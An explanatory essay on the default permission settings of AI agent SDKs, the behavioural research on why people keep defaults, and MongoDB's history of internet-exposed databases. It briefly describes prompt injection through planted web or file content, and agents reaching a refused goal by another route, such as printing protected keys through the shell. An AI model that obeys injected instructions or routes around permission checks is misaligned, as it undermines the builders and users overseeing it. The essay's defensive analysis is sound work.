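# Secure-by-default software and the default settings of AI agent SDKs

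## What an agent SDK is and what its defaults decide

An agent SDK (software development kit) is a software library for building AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as a shell, a browser or a database, to carry out a task. The model itself produces only text, so the SDK supplies the loop, the code that executes the tools, and the permission settings that determine which tool calls run.

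Each of those settings has a default, the value it has when nobody has chosen one. The vendor (the company or project that ships the SDK) picks these values before it knows who will use the library or for what. Software is secure by default if its untouched configuration resists common attacks and mistakes, at no extra charge. Some vendors aim for that, while others ship permissive settings because a product with few restrictions tends to work the first time someone tries it. Makers of databases, routers, browsers and office software faced the same choice long before AI agents existed.

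### One run, step by step

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains its Claude Agent SDK with a short programming example. A developer gives the agent the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The SDK sends this to the model together with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the project's tests in a shell. The SDK runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures, to the model. The model then requests the contents of two files. After receiving them, it requests an edit and a second test run, and every test passes. The model's last reply contains text and no tool call, so the loop ends. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for its Copilot agent, with one call to the model per pass.

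Defaults matter between the model's request to run a command and its execution, because nothing happens on the machine until the SDK acts on the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Agent SDK puts each request through a fixed series of checks. First, code that the developer has written for this purpose can refuse the request. The SDK then applies rules that forbid certain calls, followed by rules that require confirmation for others. Next it applies the session's permission mode, which may approve all remaining requests, and then any rules that approve particular tools in advance. If none of these checks settles the matter, the SDK calls a function in the developer's application, which can ask a person to decide.

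Because the steps run in order, a call that an earlier step approves never reaches that last function. A developer who writes a review step there and also puts the tool on the pre-approved list may not notice that the review never takes place.

The SDK then runs the request, refuses it or pauses for approval. If the SDK refuses, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The agent may still reach the same end by a route that the rules do not cover. If approval is needed, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the company's Agents SDK stops the run and gives the application a list of pending calls, with the tool's name and arguments for each. The application can save the paused run to disk, collect a person's answer later, and resume where the run left off. The person sees an approval prompt, a request to allow one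 specific action before the agent takes it. The application can also extend an approval to later calls to the same tool, which then go through without a prompt for the rest of the run.

All of this checking happens in ordinary software outside the model. Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. Telling an agent to leave the production database alone therefore does not block access to it, as a setting that makes the database unreachable would.

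### The settings that have a default

Approval is the setting people encounter first. Few SDKs prompt for every action, so the default determines which calls run freely, such as reading a file in the project, and which need approval. In bypass mode, the most permissive setting, the agent acts with no approval prompts and no other check in their place.

An agent can run its commands on a developer's laptop, on the server that hosts the application, inside a container, or on the vendor's machines, and the location determines how much it can damage. A sandbox limits the possible damage further because the operating system or container restricts which files and network connections the agent can use, whatever it tries.

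Which files and network addresses an agent can reach is a separate matter from when it must stop for approval, although the two are easy to confuse. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* give an example of what goes wrong when someone mistakes one for the other. A rule can forbid the agent's file-reading tool from opening the folder that holds a user's login keys, but the agent can still print those keys with a shell command, because the rule applies only to the file-reading tool. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in rules on writing, where a script that the agent starts can open files itself and write to a protected directory. A reader therefore has to consider the default settings together, because a strict approval rule may protect very little if the shell is unlimited.

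Credentials are the keys and passwords that software uses to prove its identity to other services. Developers often keep them in environment variables, which a program passes to any program it starts. An agent started by an application can therefore inherit the application's keys unless the developer prevents it. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that in most production deployments the agent carries its authentication tokens as it works, so a compromised agent "takes the keys with it". Anthropic recommends having a separate program, outside the agent's reach, add the key to each request after the request leaves the agent, so that the agent can use the service without ever holding the key. Developers have to build this arrangement, whereas agents can inherit keys without any extra work.

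The last setting is the network address where a server listens. Agents often reach their tools through a server, a program that waits for requests. If it listens at 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it listens at 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on every network the machine belongs to, which may include the public internet. Changing one short string in a configuration file switches between the two. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, recommends ("SHOULD") that servers running locally listen only on localhost. It requires ("MUST") servers to check which website a browser's request comes from, since otherwise a malicious site could use a visitor's browser to reach a server on the visitor's own machine. Each server's developer still chooses the address, because the specification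 doesn't supply the server software.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found each of these settings in most of the 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026. Sixteen had limits on scope (such as permitted directories and networks), 15 had run-time approval, and 14 let users write rules.

### Who can change what

Four parties have a stake in an SDK's default settings. The vendor ships them. The builder, a developer or firm that uses the SDK to make an agent, may change them. The user gives the finished agent its tasks. A third party neither built nor chose the agent but can be harmed by it, like a customer whose records are in a database that the agent can delete. One person can be both builder and user, like a programmer who runs a coding agent on a laptop.

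An override is any change that a builder or user makes to a default, usually with a flag or a line in a settings file.

| Setting | What the builder can do | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of actions | Set the mode and rules in code or settings files | Answer prompts, if the builder shows any; edit the rules on their own machine |
| Where code runs | Choose the machine, container or sandbox | Choose only when running the agent themselves |
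| Files and network | Set the working directory, path rules and network limits | Add directories or addresses on their own machine |
| Credentials | Decide which keys enter the agent's environment | Decide which accounts to connect |
| Listening address | Choose the address and put a login in front of it | Choose only when running the server themselves |

The vendor has no column because it can set every one of these values, at least for new installations. It has less control over existing ones. Anthropic, for example, ties the program that runs the agent to the version of the SDK package, so a changed default reaches an application only when the builder updates the package.

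Third parties have no column either, for the opposite reason: they can't change any settings. They can still affect what an agent attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack changes the model's requests but not the settings, so the settings determine how far the attack gets.

In a company, an administrator may also impose rules that neither the builder nor the user can lift. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it, regardless of the level at which either was set. Permissions tend to loosen through small changes that accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and that current products have no principled way to narrow it again.

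### Two principles from 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that a request fails unless some rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. The later review *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to enter from the street.

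Their argument rests on the fact that designers make mistakes. In a large system somebody will overlook something, and the default then determines what happens to it. If the system lists what people may do, a faulty rule tends to refuse a legitimate request, and the person refused notices, so the fault is found quickly. If the system instead lists what people may not do, a faulty rule tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

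Another of the eight is "psychological acceptability". The interface must be easy enough that people routinely apply the protection correctly, and it should match their own idea of what they want to protect. If they must translate that idea into an unfamiliar language of rules, they will make errors. The paper's glossary also defines a precursor of the approval prompt, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that creates an opportunity for human judgment.

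A restrictive default that nobody needs to change is about the easiest protection to apply, so the two principles conflict only when the work requires something the default refuses. With agents this happens constantly. Developers can list in advance what a conventional program needs, but an agent works out its actions as it goes. Wang and colleagues argue that a user cannot specify beforehand every permission a task will require, because new sub-goals appear along the way. Refusal by default therefore keeps interrupting legitimate work, which adds time and clicks and causes some tasks to fail. People who see many prompts may fall into approval fatigue, the habit of accepting them unread. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the 1975 list to agents and acknowledges that people tend to avoid or disable security that burdens them too much.

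Saltzer and Schroeder count it as an advantage that people notice wrongful refusals, because faults that people notice get fixed. But these refusals also lead to complaints, which put pressure on a vendor with paying customers. A wrongful permission causes no complaints until something breaks, and the person harmed may not be a customer. So even if the two errors were equally common, a vendor that listened to its customers would hear mostly about wrongful refusals.

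### Three kinds of weak default

A vendor may ship a setting with an open default, so that protection depends on the builder knowing about the setting and changing it. Wang and colleagues cite Aider, a coding agent that comes with no sandbox, as an example of this approach, which they call frictionless but prone to incidents. Anyone can detect the weakness by installing the product and inspecting it without changing any settings.

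A default may also be strict but routinely overridden. A fresh installation then looks fine, and the weakness shows only in the configurations people actually run. The instructor behind the UT Austin slides shows students one such configuration from the instructor's own laptop, where a single entry approves every shell command and about twenty rules block the classic disasters. The instructor tells students not to start there, but defends the setup because everything of value is backed up elsewhere and the instructor reviews the changes. That reasoning is sound enough for the laptop. It would be much less so for a server that holds other people's data, where the same entry would have the same effect.

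Finally, a tutorial may override a strict default. Builders commonly start from sample code, so they may never run the default. The example at the end of Anthropic's explanation of the agent loop approves its tools in advance so that the agent can run unattended. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a sample agent needs approval before it cancels a customer's order, but the code that follows approves every paused call without asking anyone.

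Neither example is a serious lapse. Anthropic's lists particular tools and caps the number of turns, so it is much less permissive than bypass mode. OpenAI's technically overrides no default, because the example itself turned on the approval requirement. OpenAI also publishes another example that asks a person and treats any answer except yes as a refusal. But a builder who copies the shorter OpenAI example gets an approval check that always passes.

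An installation with its protections off looks much the same from outside whether the cause was an open default, a routine override or a tutorial, but the cases differ in who made the decision. The vendor chose the open default. The builder or user made the routine override, perhaps after the hundredth prompt. In the tutorial case, the builder formally made the decision, but did so by pasting in a line that the vendor had written.

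A restrictive default lasts only if the vendor keeps shipping it after customers complain and builders leave it on when they have a deadline. A vendor could keep a setting for years that nearly every builder turns off. A builder who loosens the setting benefits immediately because tasks finish without interruption. Any resulting loss may fall on the builder, the user, or a third party who had no control over the setting, and the vendor can reply that the product was safe when it shipped.

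## Experiments on why people keep defaults

Over the past 25 years, psychologists and economists have found that defaults often strongly affect what people choose, though a default should matter little to somebody who knows what they want and can change the setting in a minute. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is. The findings apply only by analogy to whether builders will keep an SDK's restrictive defaults, because the people studied were mostly deciding about pensions, organ donation, health care or purchases. The analogy fits some settings much better than others.

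### Effort, endorsement and loss

Researchers usually compare opt-in, where something happens only if a person asks for it, with opt-out, where it happens unless the person refuses. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier framework that gives three reasons why people might keep a default. Each reason leads to a prediction about a builder reading an SDK's quick-start page, the short tutorial that gets a first agent running.

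People keep defaults partly because changing one means finding the setting, understanding it and editing something. On this account, the builder runs the agent with whatever settings the quick-start page leaves in place, and opens the permissions documentation only when something fails. A vendor could then make a restriction last longer by making it more tedious to remove. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that Chile did this with organ donation, where people could once refuse to be donors by ticking a box when renewing an identity card, but later needed a notarised statement.

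People may also read the default as advice. An employee may assume the company picked a sensible pension fund, and a builder may assume the vendor knows the risks of its own product. This effect depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who doubted the motives of whoever had set them. A builder who thinks a vendor ships strict settings mainly to avoid blame has a reason to override them.

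The remaining explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. People treat the default as their starting point and judge every alternative as a change from it. If a builder's first agent asks for permission before it runs a shell command, turning off the prompt feels like giving up some safety. If the first agent runs commands without asking, adding the prompt feels like giving up speed. The builder's preference between the same two configurations may therefore depend on which came first.

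All three accounts predict that builders will tend to leave the settings of a new installation alone. They also predict that builders will tend to keep the looser setting when a tutorial overrides a strict default. Copying the line that overrides the default is less work than deleting it. The line also looks like the vendor's advice, perhaps more so than the default does, because somebody visibly wrote it. Finally, builders get used to the unrestricted agent.

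### Organ donors

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published the best-known evidence in *Science* in 2003. According to Columbia Business School, they wanted to explain why only 28 percent of Americans sign a donor card when 85 percent support organ donation.

In an online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state and decided whether to be organ donors. Some learned that residents were not donors unless they said so, others that residents were donors unless they objected, and a third group had to choose without any default. Under opt-in 42 percent ended up as donors, against 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent with no default. Effort alone cannot explain the 40-point gap between opt-in and opt-out, because changing the answer took only one click. The result without a default also suggests that most respondents were willing to donate and that the opt-in rule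 held many of them back. The choice was hypothetical, though, so people might decide differently about real donation.

Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four opt-in countries on their chart, the share of people who counted as consenting to organ donation ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries, it was 85.9 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in the others. The lowest opt-out rate, in Sweden, was still 58 percentage points above the highest opt-in rate, in the Netherlands.

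Readers often overinterpret the chart. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?* that even Daniel Kahneman misinterpreted the findings, and quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describing the figures as the percentage of people willing to donate. In an opt-out country, the figure counts everybody who has not filed an objection, including people who have never thought about it. It is good evidence that few people change the default, but weak evidence of what they want.

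The effect on actual donations was far smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001, and controlling for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16 percent. Families can still object, and doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent. A 2019 review, *Does changing defaults save lives?*, concluded that presumed consent is one factor among many and stressed investment in the hospitals and staff that recover organs. Similarly, the share of software installations that keep a strict setting may be a poor guide to how much harm the setting prevents, because other factors also affect whether harm occurs.

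### Pension savers

Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded from the employee's salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that stopped asking employees to sign up and began enrolling them automatically. Participation was much higher among people hired after the change than among those hired before it.

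A large share of the employees hired under automatic enrolment also kept both the contribution rate and the investment fund that the company had chosen, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia (the effort explanation) and to employees taking the default as investment advice (the endorsement explanation).

This combination was not necessarily a good one. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea on simulations from an earlier version of their paper. The simulations suggested that after only a few years, people who kept the default might have saved less in total than under a plan that made them decide for themselves. The default brought in people who would have saved nothing, but it also kept some people at a low rate when they would otherwise have chosen a higher one. Similarly, a careful builder who might otherwise have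 set tighter limits could accept an SDK's middling defaults.

The effect of automatic enrolment on participation in retirement savings plans shrinks over time, partly because many workers hired without it enrol later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* reproduces a chart of participation by months since hiring. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment, participation was about 25 percent after one month, about 55 percent after two, and 80 percent by month 20. Comparing the two groups soon after hiring therefore overstates the lasting difference.

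*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of defaults on long-run saving in nine 401(k) plans. Many employees leave the firm, often before they have stayed long enough to keep the employer's full matching contribution, and many withdraw their balance when they go. After accounting for this, the paper finds that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income. Automatic escalation, a default that raises the contribution rate step by step, added 0.3 percent. Only 40 percent of people with an escalation default accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, and Laibson and Beshears (2024), discussing an earlier draft, add that more opted out later.

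The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* compares an optimistic estimate with a realistic one based on people's actual behaviour. At firms that already enrolled people automatically and then added escalation, the gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change was 1.8 percent of income in the optimistic estimate and 0.3 percent in the realistic one. At firms that adopted both at once, the estimates were 3.5 percent and 0.8 percent.

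The withdrawals and the refused increases are different failures. An employee who leaves and empties the account never rejected the default, which stopped protecting the savings at that point, whereas one who refuses an increase has noticed that the default is about to cost more and switched it off. Agent approvals are more like the refused increases, because the person affected feels the burden each time the restriction applies.

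### The dispute over size

To compare experiments that measure different outcomes, researchers convert each result into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For yes-or-no choices, a common conversion is d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' proportions. The 82 and 42 percent in the online organ experiment give a d of about 0.86.

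Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average default effect of 0.68 standard deviations across 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, this amounted to about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely, with 46 datasets showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no significant effect, and two showing an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers estimated that only about 2 percent of this variation came from sampling chance.

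Jachimowicz and colleagues also tried to find out which of the three explanations accounted for the differences. Two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design would have suggested endorsement, saved effort or made the default feel like the status quo. Studies that scored higher on endorsement or the status quo had larger effects, though the status quo result weakened under a stricter statistical check. Effort scores made no difference. Effort may still matter, because the raters were guessing at what participants had thought and, as the researchers point out, few of the studies made opting out harder or easier. In real settings, the difficulty of opting out varies a good deal.

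*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) covers a much wider range of interventions. A nudge changes how choices are presented while leaving every option open. Defaults are one kind, and others include reminders, simpler information and letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The average effect size across more than 200 publications was 0.43, corrected from 0.45 in the first published version. The first version reported 0.62 for defaults.

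Publication bias may inflate these averages, because journals prefer positive results and a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if its estimated effect happens to be large. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise estimate from each study. Defaults belong to the "structure" group, along with other changes to how options are arranged.

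| Kind of nudge | Average d, uncorrected | After correction | After correction, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (includes defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

After correction for publication bias, the data favour no average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the main analysis favours neither an effect nor its absence, and the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.43. When only the most precise estimates are counted, the data favour an effect by about three to one. The title of the paper by Maier and colleagues, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", therefore fits reminders and leaflets better than defaults, although their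 correction cuts the estimate for the group that includes defaults by more than half.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They made an exception for defaults, but the only work they cite for it is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so their support is less independent than it sounds. The meta-analysis's own check for missing studies oddly suggested that the literature lacked *larger* effects and that the true average was nearer 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about their tests for bias because the results vary so much.

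Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, argues that the original and corrected averages are both meaningless because they combine studies that measure different things. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives an example from the same data. In one cafeteria experiment, customers ate more when the portions were larger. The study was entered with an effect of 3.08, mainly because everybody who finished the dish got the same score. The post also objects to the corrections, which assume that true effects spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies many harmful nudges that nobody published. But the published record would look much the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. Using only the positive results and allowing for selection, Replication Index estimates their average at 0.37,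 with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoid much of the publication problem by using every trial, published or not, from two large American "nudge units", teams that test such interventions for governments. In these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge tested. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) raise the same objection to the 8.7-point average as to the other averages. Neither figure isolates defaults, so the sixfold gap is a reason for caution about published effect sizes in general, but it can't show how much to discount the published effects of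 defaults.

Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses and over 1,600 studies, which found that the average effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero after correction. Analyses that separate nudges by technique still find an effect for defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates an effect size of 0.58 from 14 observations, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarises a study of 78 nudges in food service, in which only the 12 that changed the default worked. However, *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites recent policy studies in which donation defaults did not increase donations.

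It seems that defaults change people's choices more reliably than other nudges do, but that the effect is usually smaller than in the famous examples and that nobody can predict its size well for a new setting. A vendor that wants to know how many builders will keep a strict setting has to measure it.

### From savers to builders

Savers hardly notice the effect of a low pension contribution on any one day. The loss comes decades later, and they never reach a point where they have to deal with it. An approval default, by contrast, stops the work until the user responds, possibly many times an hour.

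As an invented example, suppose an agent asks 20 times an hour and each answer takes ten seconds, for a total of 200 seconds an hour. If turning the default off takes one minute, the change saves time overall after 18 minutes, even without counting the irritation or the time the agent sits idle while the person is elsewhere. From then on, keeping the default takes more effort than changing it, a point the saver may not reach for years.

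Loss aversion will probably fade as well, because the reference point can move. After one session in bypass mode, an uninterrupted agent may feel normal. Endorsement could last longer, since repetition alone does not make the vendor's advice less credible. But a builder who has approved 200 harmless commands has some evidence that the vendor was too cautious. That evidence is weak because the commands the prompt is meant to catch are rare, though the builder may not recognize this. Browser warnings are a closer precedent than pensions, because people also see them repeatedly.

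According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, and not on whether they decide quickly or deliberately or whether anyone tells them about the nudge. Most Americans approve of organ donation, so an opt-out rule pushes them in a direction they already lean. A builder with a deadline wants the task finished, so a permissive default would probably last longer than one that requires approval. Consistent with this, Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults were stronger in consumer purchases and weaker in environmental choices, and they speculated that people hold firmer preferences about the environment.

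Other SDK settings behave much more like the pension. A server that listens only on localhost doesn't interrupt anyone as long as its users are on the same machine. A limit on which folders an agent may read goes unnoticed if the agent doesn't need the others. Builders have no strong preference about these settings and may never learn that they exist. Columbia Business School notes that clicking "next" through a quick software installation means accepting defaults. Inertia should be strongest for settings accepted this way.

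The tendency to keep defaults preserves unsafe settings as well as safe ones. Most builders with a local agent will probably keep a default localhost address without thinking about it. Most will probably also keep a default that lets the agent inherit the application's keys, because the agent works and nothing prompts them to check. The vendor's choice therefore probably matters most for settings that builders rarely notice, where a safe default takes little work to ship and an unsafe one can remain for years. For approvals, the default determines the builder's experience in the first hour, but after that much depends on how often the agent asks for approval.

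A builder may not notice a restrictive default until it blocks something. A builder who moves the server to another machine may find that nothing can connect, and a search for the error may well turn up advice to use 0.0.0.0. The restriction is now a visible problem that the builder can fix by changing one line, so inertia no longer keeps the default in place. The new setting is then likely to persist as the default did, because the server works and the builder has no reason to return to the file.

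In the pension studies, an employee who opts out changes only their own savings, but a builder who turns off an agent's approvals does so for everyone who uses the agent and for third parties whose data it can reach. The share of builders who keep a default therefore doesn't show how many people it protects. If 95 of 100 builders keep the strict setting but the other five run the most heavily used agents, the setting covers few of the people it was meant to protect.

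## MongoDB and databases left open to the internet

For years MongoDB, a database popular with web developers, accepted connections from any network and required no password by default. Its maker, also called MongoDB, restricted the default network access in two steps, in 2014 and 2017. Security researchers have counted exposed MongoDB servers since 2015, and their counts give some idea of how much a safer default listening address helps once developers start changing it.

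### What a stranger can do with an open port

Other computers connect to a server program through the machine's network address and a port, a number that identifies the program. MongoDB uses port 27017 by default. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of the machine's network addresses, instead of just on localhost, only a firewall or a password keeps strangers out.

MongoDB supported passwords, but they were off by default. Anyone who could connect to an installation with default settings could list, copy, change and delete its databases. Redis, an in-memory database, was open in the same way, and its manual warns that a stranger can wipe an exposed server with a single command. None of this requires a software flaw. *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026) points out that the attacker uses only the permissions that the installation gives to everybody.

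An obscure address offers no protection either. The creator of Redis, who writes as antirez, calls it trivial to scan all ordinary internet addresses and says he did so with his own tool 20 years earlier. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services, lets anyone look up the results of such scans.

Older databases already had safer defaults. Shodan's founder, John Matherly, notes in *It's the Data, Stupid!* that MySQL and PostgreSQL listened on localhost and required some form of authorisation. According to the security company Rapid7, newer products tended to be wide open so that people could easily try them on their own machines.

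### From the first complaints to version 3.6

Users asked MongoDB early on for a safer default address. In the company's public bug tracker, Nakano called the setting "a little bit danger" and asked whether the server could listen only on localhost. Jonas H, in *mongod should not bind to 0.0.0.0 by default*, wanted the change to protect "stupid people (like me)". McCallum (2011), in *[mongodb] make mongod bind to localhost by default*, recorded that Fedora, a Linux distribution, made the change in its own package in March 2011.

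The best-known complaint came from Roman Shtylman, and Shodan dates it to February 2012. In *[SECURITY] mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*, he objected that the package for Debian, another Linux distribution, left users vulnerable if they did not know about the setting. He wanted the default to be as locked down as possible and to open up only at the user's request, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

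MongoDB fixed this in version 2.6, released on 8 April 2014 (MongoDB, 2014), by adding one line to the configuration file in its main Linux packages. The program itself still listened on 0.0.0.0 if nobody gave it an address, as the MongoDB engineer Ritter mentioned in *resmoke.py should configure servers to listen only on localhost* while discussing the company's test software. People who downloaded the program without a package did not get the new line. MongoDB also told users, in a comment in the packaged file that it later corrected, to remove the line if they wanted to listen on all interfaces.

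Even this limited change caused trouble for customers. A replica set, a group of servers that hold copies of the same data, would not work until somebody edited the new line, and according to a MongoDB documentation ticket, many customers were expected to run into this. On some Linux systems, upgrading from version 2.4 to 2.6.0 also replaced the customer's configuration file with the new one. MongoDB (2014) warned that this could seriously affect a production system, partly because of the localhost address. It advised customers to save the old file, restore it after the upgrade and review the new defaults. The advice was reasonable for keeping a database running, but a customer who restored the old file without reviewing the defaults kept the open address in the new version.

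Fedora's package briefly became unsafe again when a packager who was tidying the configuration files misread MongoDB's help text, "all local ips by default". In February 2015 Brown (2015), in *MongoDB Security & Defaults*, asked about the change after reading an article on exposed databases, and Skalický (2015), in *[mongodb] Revert bind_ip change in configuration files from version 2.6.6-4*, restored localhost three days later. The mistake had reached only Fedora's development version.

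At this stage MongoDB treated exposed databases as a user error. After Matherly published his count in July 2015, Kelly Stirman, a vice-president at the company, told SecurityWeek that there was "no security issue with MongoDB" and that the risk came from how users might configure their deployments.

In late December 2016, Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found a database whose contents an attacker had replaced with a ransom note. By 9 January 2017, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017), the attacks had affected more than a quarter of the MongoDB databases reachable from the internet. Rapid7 reported that some attackers deleted the data without keeping a copy, so victims who paid them got nothing back. In September 2017 a second wave hit 26,000 servers within a few days.

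Between the two waves, MongoDB changed its server to listen only on localhost unless somebody configured another address, according to the 17 May summary in MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (SERVER-28229, 2017). Deleting the address line therefore no longer opened the server to outside connections. MongoDB also planned a startup warning that would explain how to accept those connections, and added a flag, `--bind_ip_all`, for people who wanted the old behaviour. According to MongoDB's *Make JSTests use the localhost network interface*, the company's own developers had to add many 0.0.0.0 overrides to keep their tests running.

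MongoDB released the change in version 3.6 in December 2017. A month earlier, in The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), chief technology officer Eliot Horowitz said that unless a user explicitly turned on networking, "that entire method of doing ransomware goes away". He added that the company could not help people who turned on networking without a password, but he hoped that having to do it consciously would make them think. Ottenheimer gave a commercial reason for the change in *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features*, writing that users had adopted MongoDB because it was easy to install, but also expected a balance between performance and safety that only secure defaults could provide. Users had been asking for the change for more than five years, so the ransom attacks probably did more than their requests to cause it.

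### Six counts that do not match

Matherly repeated his search in December 2015 and reported it in Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*. Other researchers, including the Swiss firm BinaryEdge, ran their own scans. SiliconANGLE's *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web* (2015) reports BinaryEdge's results.

| Date | Source | What the figure covers | MongoDB servers |
|---|---|---|---|
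| February 2015 | Saarland University students, in SecurityWeek | Exposed | nearly 40,000 |
| July 2015 | Shodan | No authorisation enabled | nearly 30,000 |
| August 2015 | BinaryEdge, in SiliconANGLE | Exposed | over 39,000 |
| December 2015 | Shodan | Public and unauthenticated | at least 35,000 |
| January 2017 | Rapid7 | Found on the internet, half of them held for ransom | about 56,000 |
| January 2026 | Morag, using Shodan | No access restrictions, out of more than 200,000 discoverable | about 3,100 |

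The first three figures probably differ because the researchers searched differently, not because 10,000 servers disappeared by July and almost as many came back by August. Rapid7 warns against comparing its numbers with other people's, because it skips networks whose owners opt out, and many networks block its scans. It also never tries to log in, so its 56,000 may include servers that had a password. Nobody knows how many MongoDB installations existed at each date, so none of the counts gives the proportion of builders who left a server open.

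The two Shodan counts from 2015 are the fairest comparison. The number of open servers rose by more than 5,000 in the five months between them, and by then the main packages had listened on localhost for over a year. Morag also used Shodan, which makes the drop to 3,100 more believable than if he had used a different scanner, though he may have defined an open server differently from Matherly.

Of the 3,100 open servers, 1,416 contained a ransom note, and more than 98 percent of the notes listed the same Bitcoin wallet. Morag suggests that the attacker may have earned up to $842,000. That figure assumes that the owners of all the other open servers had paid, but he offers no evidence that they did.

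### Why newer versions were open too

In July 2015 Matherly thought the problem might go away as people moved to versions with the safer default. In December the most common version among the open servers was 3.0.7, with 3,010 instances. He suggested that many people were changing the default, or were upgrading and keeping their old configuration files.

The Saarland students had already explained why developers remove the address line that limits the database to localhost. Companies often run a database and the application that uses it on separate machines, and the application can't connect while that line is in place.

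Matherly's figures could also have a cause that he did not consider. Version 3.0 relied on its packaged configuration file to restrict it to localhost, so somebody who ran the program without that file could be exposed without overriding anything. His list also shows that new defaults spread slowly. Three releases of the older 2.4 series accounted for 7,038 of the open servers in his top five versions, against 4,266 for the two releases of 3.0. One of the three, 2.4.14, came out in April 2015, a year after version 2.6, and still listened on 0.0.0.0, so users who stayed on 2.4 and installed its updates did not get the safer setting.

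Version 3.6 closed the gap for MongoDB running outside a container, but containers created another. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and inside one, localhost means the container itself. A database that listens only on localhost inside its container cannot serve an application in another container. A post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, *Docker上MongoDB=v3.6につながらない*, reports this failure after an upgrade to 3.6 and gives a one-line fix that makes the server listen on 0.0.0.0. The official MongoDB image uses its start script to make the server reachable. *Tripping up on Mongo Docker's use of ENTRYPOINT and CMD* (jakekara, 2020) describes learning this after starting the server without the script.

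Morag searched Docker Hub, a public library of container images, for that kind of line. He found 763 images uploaded over three months. Most appeared to be personal experiments, but two came from projects with more than 15,000 downloads each. The line does no harm by itself, because outsiders cannot reach a container until somebody connects its port to the host machine's network. But builders commonly make that connection, which lets anyone who can reach the machine use the database.

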